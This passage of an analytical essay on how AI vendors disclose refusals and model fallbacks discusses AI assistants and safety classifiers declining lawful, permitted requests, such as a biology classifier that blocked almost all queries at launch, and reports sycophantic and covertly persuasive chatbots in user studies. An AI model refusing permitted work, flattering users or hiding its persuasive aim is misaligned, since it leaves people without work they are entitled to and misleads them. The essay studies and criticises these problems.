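Notifying users of each fallback would only partly improve the vendor's position. The notice would stop them from mistaking the weaker model's work for the stronger model's, which would also answer much of the concern in the 2026 proposal. But it would arrive after the sale, and using a deceptive claim to make first contact with a buyer can break the law even if the buyer learns the truth later. The FTC also doesn't accept a money-back guarantee as a defence to deceptive advertising, though it may consider an honoured guarantee when deciding whether to prosecute.

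The FTC is unlikely to object to a vendor using a classifier to block cyberattacks, and most buyers would probably approve. But safety doesn't justify advertising an agent that does whatever buyers ask, since the vendor could easily have kept the classifier and changed the slogan.

The vendor's most practical defence may be that the product is cheap and easy to try. The FTC looks closely at a case before bringing it when the product is inexpensive, bought often and easy to evaluate, because a seller that depends on repeat custom has little reason to mislead people. A monthly subscription with a free trial fits that description fairly well, but less so if the service switches to a fallback model without notice, because a customer who gets a weak letter about rent arrears can't tell whether the advertised model wrote it.

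## What honest disclosure of an assistant's limits would contain

If the vendor disclosed its fallbacks, the owner of the lettings agency would know which model wrote the weak letter. That would be fairer to the owner, but might not make refusals and fallbacks less annoying. No researchers seem to have warned people that an assistant would decline requests and then had it decline them. In the closest experiments, they warned people about mistakes.

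### Preparing people for an imperfect assistant

*Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) tested whether a warning softens disappointment. The researchers built an email assistant that highlighted meeting requests and was right only half the time, though people in earlier tests had expected about 75%. Before using it, some participants saw a dial with the 50% figure, some saw examples of how the assistant made decisions, and some got a slider for trading missed requests against false alarms, while a comparison group got none of these.

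The assistant came in two versions, each of which got 10 of 20 emails wrong. One version's errors were mostly false alarms, in which it highlighted emails that contained no meeting request. The other's were mostly missed requests, which users had to find and schedule by hand. Without preparation, people rated their acceptance of the version that missed requests at 4.56 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.02 for the version that gave false alarms. Preparation raised acceptance of the version that missed requests to 5.23 and satisfaction with it from 3.86 to 4.43. It made no significant difference for the other version, which had come close to what people expected.

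This supports the final step of the marketing argument, since people who had been led to expect less minded the same failures less. It doesn't fit Oliver's equation exactly, because in that equation a lower expectation changes satisfaction by the same amount however well the product performs. But the contrast between the two versions may be partly chance, because only 23 unprepared people used the overlooking version and 21 the over-eager one. The overlooking version is the closer match for an assistant that over-refuses, because it left people with work they had expected the software to do. However, it overlooked requests by mistake, and nobody had reason to think it was unwilling.

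Even a plain number only partly corrected people's expectations. In a separate study by the same researchers, people who saw the dial expected the assistant to be right about 68% of the time, compared with 79% for people who didn't. The dial closed only about 40% of the gap to the true figure. But participants in the main experiment spent an average of 15 seconds on the preparation, so a vendor might not need to write much to get some benefit.

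Indirect hints seem to have even less effect. In 2024, two researchers showed 45 people screenshots of an unnamed chatbot with 26 different requests typed in, and asked how likely it was to handle each one. People thought it most likely to answer factual questions, such as the capital of Portugal, and least likely to open files on their computer or remember earlier conversations. The researchers tried making the chatbot look like a technical terminal or a paper notebook, but most ratings hardly changed. With about 15 people per design, the study could have missed small or moderate effects. The requests also covered only what a chatbot might be able to do, and left out what it might agree to do.

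### Warnings that people ignore or take too far

General warnings do very little. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered their trust by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, but they remained about as sure as everyone else that they had been in the right. A research review also judged warning labels a weak safeguard for organisations' AI advisers, according to TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026).

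More specific information can have a much larger effect than a general label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. The chatbot moved their opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label, and by 13.1 points with a prominent label identifying it as AI. When people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its persuasive aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points. Almost everyone who saw the AI label remembered it, but it told them something they already knew.

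A notice that an assistant "has safety features" would probably be as uninformative as the AI label. The owner of the lettings agency doesn't know which kinds of letters the assistant declines to write, and a disclosure could list them.

Warnings can also discourage people from accepting good answers. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people difficult logic questions and asked them to estimate the number of beans in a jar. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o, some of it wrong, and answered again. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it. The reminder helped on the logic questions. Among people who had first disagreed with the advice, 71% of those who saw the reminder switched when the advice was correct, compared with 66% of those who didn't see it. When the advice was wrong, 44% switched with the reminder and 56%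 without it. The reminder did not clearly improve the bean estimates.

Another group saw low-confidence words in the model's answers highlighted in colour. On the bean jars, the share of good estimates that people adopted almost in full fell from 47% to 30%. A vague statement that an assistant "may decline some requests" could similarly lead the owner to stop asking for letters that the assistant would have written well.

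The position of a warning may matter less than its content, but the evidence is thin. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, tested small, bold and banner disclaimers on 52 people and found no significant difference in how much the disclaimers influenced them. People who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, so the question evidently measured influence poorly. Some participants took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the AI more. A vendor could therefore gain trust by admitting faults in general terms without giving users anything they could act on.

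### What vendors publish now

System cards contain the most detail and probably have the fewest ordinary readers. Anthropic disclosed Fable 5's hidden restriction in one paragraph of such a document. Usage policies are shorter, but they are only a rough guide to refusals.

The warnings that most users see are single lines about accuracy. ChatGPT's early homepage, for example, carried the line "May occasionally generate incorrect information", which The Verge's *OpenAI isn't doing enough to make ChatGPT's limitations clear* criticised as inadequate. Such a line may lower users' expectations of how competent the assistant is, but it doesn't change their expectations of whether it will do what they ask.

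Even warnings about accuracy have become rarer in some areas. Researchers gave 500 health questions and 1,500 medical images to models from OpenAI, Google and about a dozen other developers. Only about 1% of the outputs from 2025 included a warning that the model wasn't qualified to give medical guidance, according to EMARKETER's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings*.

Anthropic publishes more detail about its fallbacks than the sales pages described earlier give about refusals. Its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which also covers the later Fable 5.1, gives examples for each of the four areas in which classifiers intervene. After a fallback, the reply is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it, and the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Users can also turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged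 request pauses the conversation.

Some details on the page would surprise most users. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a fallback. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model produces anything, including those blocked by the biology classifier. It says it charges for the categories with its lowest false-positive rates, but gives no rates, so a customer who pays for a blocked request can't check the justification.

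Whether people see the on-screen notice also depends on where they use Claude. Developers who build Claude into their software have to set up fallbacks themselves, and until they do, their program receives only a code showing why the model stopped. Someone who buys an "AI employee" from another company may therefore see only what that company chooses to pass on.

### The August 2026 biology update

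On 7 August, Anthropic announced that it had narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier. It wrote that it had intentionally blocked almost all biology queries at launch so that people in other fields could use the model while the company kept working on the classifier.

Anthropic trains the classifier on examples based on written rules, which it calls a constitution. The classifier is meant to block clearly harmful requests and "dual-use" ones, which could serve either medicine or weapons development. As a safety margin, it also blocks requests that are very likely harmless, and at launch this margin was extremely wide. Anthropic consulted experts, rewrote the rules to specify in detail which harmless uses are exempt, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

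Anthropic also described the effect in terms users could recognise. Fable 5 would now help far more often with lab results, symptoms and learning about biology, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to Opus 5. Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A biologist deciding whether to subscribe could learn more from that limit than from the percentage.

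The main omission is the absolute false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the classifier still blocks. At a hypothetical clinic, staff send 1,000 biology requests a month, and the classifier blocked all of them at launch. An 85% reduction leaves 150 blocked. If 130 of the 1,000 requests are dual-use and the classifier catches them all, it also blocks 20 of the 870 harmless ones, or 2.3%. If only 30 are dual-use, it blocks 120 of the 970 harmless ones, or 12.4%. The announced improvement is the same in both cases, but staff would be much more annoyed in the second.

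A percentage reduction also needs a starting date. On 1 September, Anthropic again announced 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions, along with roughly 60% fewer per session in cybersecurity for some users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). A customer couldn't tell from the 85% figure alone whether it described the August improvement or a further one. A further 85% reduction would leave about 2% of the original interventions (0.15 × 0.15), compared with 15% after a single reduction.

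### A standard for disclosure

A useful disclosure begins with the kinds of request the assistant declines, in the customer's own terms. A lettings agent will learn more from "help with locking out a tenant" than from "harmful content". The vendor should include lawful requests that the assistant often declines by mistake, since customers are least likely to foresee those refusals. It should also name similar jobs the assistant does well, so that the warning doesn't discourage people from asking for them. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* does this for cybersecurity, listing penetration testing as likely to trigger a fallback and secure coding as still available.

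Customers also need to know what happens next. The owner has to write the letter after a refusal and check it more carefully after a fallback. If an assistant complies only in part, the vendor should make it say what it left out, because people often mistake partial answers for full ones. If the product works unattended, the vendor should explain whether it continues with the rest of the job after declining part of it, and how soon the customer will be told. The vendor should also disclose any charge for declined requests.

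A vendor should publish the share of all requests that its assistant declines or reroutes, and the share of harmless requests that it declines or reroutes. It can measure the second by giving the assistant a large set of ordinary tasks that a competent person has judged acceptable. It should break both figures down by subject, because an average hides concentrations in one field like the one biologists encountered with Fable 5.

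Telling users when a refusal or fallback happens has the best experimental support, although the evidence is indirect. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss a series of questions with an assistant that was either reliably right or reliably wrong. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they later followed the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the unreliable assistant at least as often as the reliable one (48% against 38%). Users are probably no better at noticing an unannounced fallback. A notice also reaches people who never saw the sales page, such as an employee whose manager bought the software.

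An appeal should give the customer a decision. Anthropic invites users to report mistaken blocks, which may improve the classifier for later users but doesn't help the current user finish the job. Its verification programmes come closer to this because they let security professionals and life-science organisations apply for less restrictive safeguards. A lettings agency has no such programme to apply to, and needs someone to review the rent letter and reply by a stated time.

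Vendors should announce changes to an assistant's limits because users learn those limits mostly through use, and an unannounced change makes what they have learned wrong. The announcement should cover looser limits as well as stricter ones, and give the date, the products affected and the figures before and after the change. According to Anthropic's help page, the biology update reached the company's own apps on 6 August and would reach versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft later, so the same model had different limits depending on where people bought it.

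Finally, the disclosure belongs beside the sales claim it qualifies, where people will see it before paying. A warning after purchase can correct customers' predictions about what the assistant will do, but it comes too late to change what they think they bought. In its launch announcement, Anthropic listed scientific research among Fable 5's strengths and discussed the risks and safeguards in the next paragraph. The help page repeats most of that list but leaves out scientific research, which makes the claim more accurate, whether or not the omission was deliberate.

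| Item | What Anthropic publishes about Fable 5 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of request | Four areas, with examples | Requests the model itself declines |
| What happens | Opus answers, or the conversation pauses | What happens in other companies' products |
| How often | Under 5% of sessions at launch; later, 85% fewer biology fallbacks | A rate for harmless requests, by subject |
| Notice | A message and a label on the reply | A guarantee for people using Claude through other software |
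| Appeal | Feedback button; verification programmes | A reply by a stated time |
| Changes | Dated announcement and help page | Absolute figures before and after |
| Placement | Strengths and safeguards in the same announcement | The extent of the biology block near the top |

### A specimen for an "AI employee"

The following text is for an invented product called Marlow. The figures are invented too.

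> Marlow is an AI employee for lettings agencies. It answers tenants, books viewings and drafts routine letters. It declines to help with lock-outs, forged documents or choosing tenants by race or religion. It also mistakenly declines some lawful letters about rent arrears. When Marlow declines a task, you get a text within five minutes listing what it has left undone, and it carries on with the rest. If our safety filter flags a request, a less capable model answers and we label the answer. We don't charge for declined requests. In October we gave Marlow 2,000 ordinary lettings tasks. It declined 24, and the less capable model answered 36. Of the 200 tasks about arrears, Marlow declined 18 and the less capable model answered 12. If you think we got it wrong, you can press "Check this" and a person will reply within one working day. We email you before we change these limits, or on the same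 day if a security threat forces us to act immediately.

Overall, 3% of the test tasks led to a refusal or a fallback, but 15% of the tasks about arrears did. An owner who wants help mainly with late payers would learn that the product is weakest at those tasks, and could still decide that it was worth the price. Under the FTC's rule on evidence, the vendor would have to run the test before publishing the numbers.

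The first two paragraphs have 50 words, which most adults can read in about 15 seconds. They should go directly under the slogan. The rest could be one click away.

### Objections

The standard requires vendors to disclose categories, which Anthropic already publishes, but not a safeguard's exact boundaries, which would help people get round it. Vendors can withhold the classifier's rules and the wording that triggers it. They can also withhold how often harmful requests get through, since that would show attackers where to concentrate. A false-alarm rate for rent letters would be of little use to attackers.

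Notices and appeals are harder to defend on this point, because each one gives an attacker the result of a test. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The charge does make repeated testing more expensive, but it also makes honest customers pay for false alarms. A better compromise is a notice that names the category of the block but not what triggered it, with appeals open only to identified customers. With those limits, both items can stay in the disclosure, and the concern about attackers barely affects the other five.

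Anthropic raised a different problem in June, arguing that a visible safeguard has to be broader than a hidden one and so catches more harmless requests. This argument applies only to telling users at the moment a safeguard acts. Better training can reduce the false alarms, since the biology classifier became much narrower while remaining visible, but that took about two months. At launch, a visible safeguard may still catch more harmless requests. Suppose a hidden safeguard would weaken 10 harmless answers and a visible one would interrupt 50 harmless requests. The 50 users would know to look elsewhere, while the 10 might rely on poor work, and anyone else with a disappointing answer could suspect sabotage. Telling users is probably still worth the extra false alarms, which make it more important to publish how often they happen.

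Hardly anyone reads long notices, so the text beside the slogan should be short, and people who skip it should be told about a limit when it applies. But a detailed document can protect people who never open it. Critics found the paragraph about Fable 5's hidden restriction within hours, and Anthropic soon made the restriction visible. The full list of categories, the test results and the record of changes can therefore be as long as necessary, provided that journalists, reviewers and corporate buyers can find them.

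Candour may well reduce sales. In the travel experiment by Khadpe and colleagues, modest labels made people much less willing to try a chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues found that specific warnings made people slightly less likely to return. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, people who saw the chatbot's instructions supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it, but the campaign had something discreditable to admit, so a vendor with ordinary safeguards might fare better. Vendors still seem to feel the pressure. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, O'Donnell quotes the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn, who thinks companies may be dropping medical disclaimers to win trust as they compete for users.

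However, Google PAIR's *Set the right expectations*, a guide for product designers, advises that admitting a prediction could be wrong may reduce trust at first but lead people to use the product more over time. This is advice rather than evidence, although the results from Kocielnik and colleagues are consistent with it for a product that disappoints. Refusals can also lose customers. Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, told Axios that the company's users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safeguards.

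This objection doesn't defeat most of the standard, because most items apply after the sale or, like news of a narrower classifier, can help the vendor. It is strongest against the item on placement. A vendor that put its refusal rate under its slogan while its rivals advertised "unfiltered answers" would probably lose customers to them, including some whom the rivals' products would refuse just as often. Few vendors are likely to do this alone, so it would probably take a rule that binds all of them.
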